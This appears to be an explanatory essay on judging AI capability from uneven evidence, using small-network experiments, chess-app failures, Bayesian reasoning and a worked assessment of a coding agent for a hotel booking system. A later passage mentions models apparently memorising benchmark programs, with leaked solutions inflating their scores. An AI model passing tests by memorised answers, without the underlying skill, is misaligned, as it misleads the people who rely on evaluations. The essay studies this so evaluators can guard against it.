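*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) looks for the causes in small networks trained on an invented task. Each board has four weights, each placed in one of five slots. Only the total weight in slot 1 matters. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The network must predict whether the next board's total in slot 1 will be low, middling or high. The correct probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25% when the switch is off, and 25%, 25%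 and 50% when it is on.

The network therefore has to add up slot 1, but is never trained on that skill separately. After training, Tsiokos fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal numbers to find out which totals they contained. The classifier recovered the total in slot 1 with 97–98% accuracy, but the totals in the other slots with only 5–10%. Training on one task had produced part of a more general skill, mainly the part the task required.

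The network's average error was less than a thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos had set. But in the worst of the specially constructed sequences, its probabilities were off by about 25 percentage points, as much as if it had the switch in the opposite state. Many misread boards had totals close to the boundary between two categories, where a small error in the sum could put them in the wrong one.

Supplying the correct totals did not always solve the problem. The network misread at most two boards when it received each total as a separate symbol, but between 10 and 317 when it received the totals as fractions. Further training on the predictions could also damage a part of the network that had been adding perfectly. Some failures remained unexplained, and Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave in the same way. Still, the experiment shows that a machine can score well on a task without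 having fully learned a simpler skill that the task involves.

### One triumph and one simple failure

Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models from late 2025 to build a web application for practising three chess endings, each with a checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, including a board with draggable pieces, but they often included impossible positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was in check. The program had loaded a chess library that could have detected the mistake.

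A person who can build an application like this would usually test whether the exercises worked, and someone who can't set up a legal chess position has rarely written hundreds of lines of code around one. Anyone who expected the same of the model might conclude from the working board alone that it understood chess, or from the impossible position alone that it couldn't program.

How far a result should change our minds about a machine's broader ability depends on how much more often machines with that ability produce the result than machines without it. Suppose there is an even chance that a machine can do a certain job. These invented figures show how one impressive success and one failure at a simple task would each change that estimate.

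| Result | Frequency among machines that can do the job | Frequency among machines that can't | New chance that this one can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a famous puzzle | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Makes an elementary mistake | 40% | 60% | 40% |

In the first row, the new chance is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), and in the second it is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6). Each result changes the estimate by ten percentage points, however impressive or embarrassing it looks. If only 5% of the machines that can't do the job could solve the puzzle, the new chance after a success would be 95%. Nobody knew in 1958 how often a machine without general intelligence could become a chess champion, and it turned out that one easily could with enough computation.

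Failure at a simple task is stronger evidence that a system is unfit for a broader job when the failure recurs in many forms and the job depends on the missing skill. KataGo's weakness against rings of stones is serious for anyone who needs a program that never loses at Go, but it doesn't make KataGo weak in ordinary games. Producing an invalid chess position is more worrying in a chess tutor than in a tax program, unless the cause is a general failure to check results.

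Elementary mistakes may also be becoming less useful as evidence. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.2 as almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick still finds important gaps, but says they are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. Testing such a model with a few trick questions could miss the kind of failure that Epoch found, such as misunderstanding an experiment's result.

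### A worked assessment

Suppose a hotel group wants to know whether an AI agent can maintain its booking system, which has 300,000 lines of code and needs about 500 changes a year. The group has tested the agent on a short programming exercise, writing a function that reports whether any two bookings for a room overlap.

**Success.** The function succeeds if it gives the right answers on a hidden set of tests, including awkward cases such as a guest arriving on the day another leaves. Once it passes, there is little room for further skill. For the system, the group sets a three-month trial of 125 changes. The system succeeds if the group's programmers accept at least 90% of the changes without major rewriting, no change loses or corrupts a booking, and typical changes don't become slower to make. The group includes the last condition because a program can keep working while its code gets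 harder to understand.

**Possibilities and shortcuts.** A thousand bookings form 499,500 pairs, but the function can check for overlaps without comparing them all. Once it sorts the bookings by arrival date, any overlap will produce at least one overlap between neighbours, so it only needs to compare the 999 neighbouring pairs. Nobody can count all the possible changes to the booking system, but its structure gives a better idea of how hard it is to change. If it has 200 parts, 19,900 pairs of parts could affect each other, but if each part uses only five others, there are at most 1,000 direct connections. A badly organised program of the same length could be much harder to maintain.

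**Growth in cost.** The group asks the agent to make similar changes to programs of 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 lines. An accepted change costs $2, $3, $4.50 and $6.75, including the cost of failed attempts. Each roughly threefold increase in size multiplies the cost by 1.5, so the forecast for 300,000 lines is about $10. The group tests this forecast before relying on it. If the actual cost is $40, the agent might no longer be able to find or keep track of the relevant code.

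The overlap problem is a common exercise, so the agent may have reproduced a known answer. In the booking system, it can search the code, edit files and run tests that people wrote earlier. Those tests help the agent by showing which attempts have failed. The group removes a few of them in a copy of the system to see how much the agent depends on them.

To test the agent, the hotel group disguises the exercise as a problem about overlapping radio frequencies and changes some of its conditions. For the larger job, it restores old copies of the system and gives the agent real requests from its private records. Public tests can be misleading. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which models given a written description of a fault found the faulty file far more often in a well-known benchmark's programs than in other programs, which suggests memorisation. Weak tests and leaked solutions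 may also have raised success rates on that benchmark severalfold. The group's programmers therefore review the agent's changes alongside people's changes without knowing which are which.

**Length.** The exercise ends when the function passes, so it can't reveal problems that build up over many changes to the booking system. Suppose 2% of the agent's changes would damage bookings, and tests and reviewers catch nine out of ten of those. Then one change in 500 causes damage. At 500 changes a year, the chance of seeing no damage is 78% over the three-month trial but only 37% over a full year. If each change also makes the next one 0.2% more expensive, a change will cost 2.7 times as much after 500 changes.

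A programmer might need 15 minutes for the exercise, while maintaining the system is a continuing job. Success on short tasks is weaker evidence of success on long ones for models than for people. Mineault and colleagues estimate that tasks recent models complete 80% of the time are about one-fifth as long as those they complete half the time. For people, the ratio is about one twenty-fifth. If a model and a person both completed 80% of one-hour tasks, these ratios would imply that the model completes half of five-hour tasks and the person half of 25-hour tasks.

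Some larger tasks are closer to software maintenance. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a best score of 56% on MirrorCode, in which agents rebuild real programs from scratch, sometimes over weeks. Anthropic reports that its newest models helped its engineers complete large software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Both kinds of work have a clearer target than maintenance, because the new program should do what the old one did. A maintainer has to decide what the program should do next, and usually gets better with experience of that program. In July, Epoch AI found little evidence that models learned from playing the same complicated board game repeatedly, though newer models or good notes might reduce this weakness.

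The exercise has fixed rules, full information, instant testing, a clear score and many published examples. The booking system has instant tests only for behaviour its programmers thought to check. Some reasons for its design exist only in the programmers' memories, and guests may discover a mistake months later. Success at the exercise therefore suggests that the agent can write small, well-specified parts of the system, but it is little evidence that the agent can recognise a harmful request or keep the code easy to change.

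The inference from the job to the exercise is stronger. Deep Blue could play chess without being able to play tic-tac-toe, but maintaining a booking system regularly involves writing functions like the one in the exercise. An agent that did the job well for a year would almost certainly pass the exercise, and one that failed most versions of it would be a bad choice for the job. If the agent passes both the exercise and the trial, the group could let it make small changes that the existing tests cover well. The group's programmers should keep reviewing every change to payments and stored bookings, since 125 changes without damage can't rule out a damage rate of about 2%.
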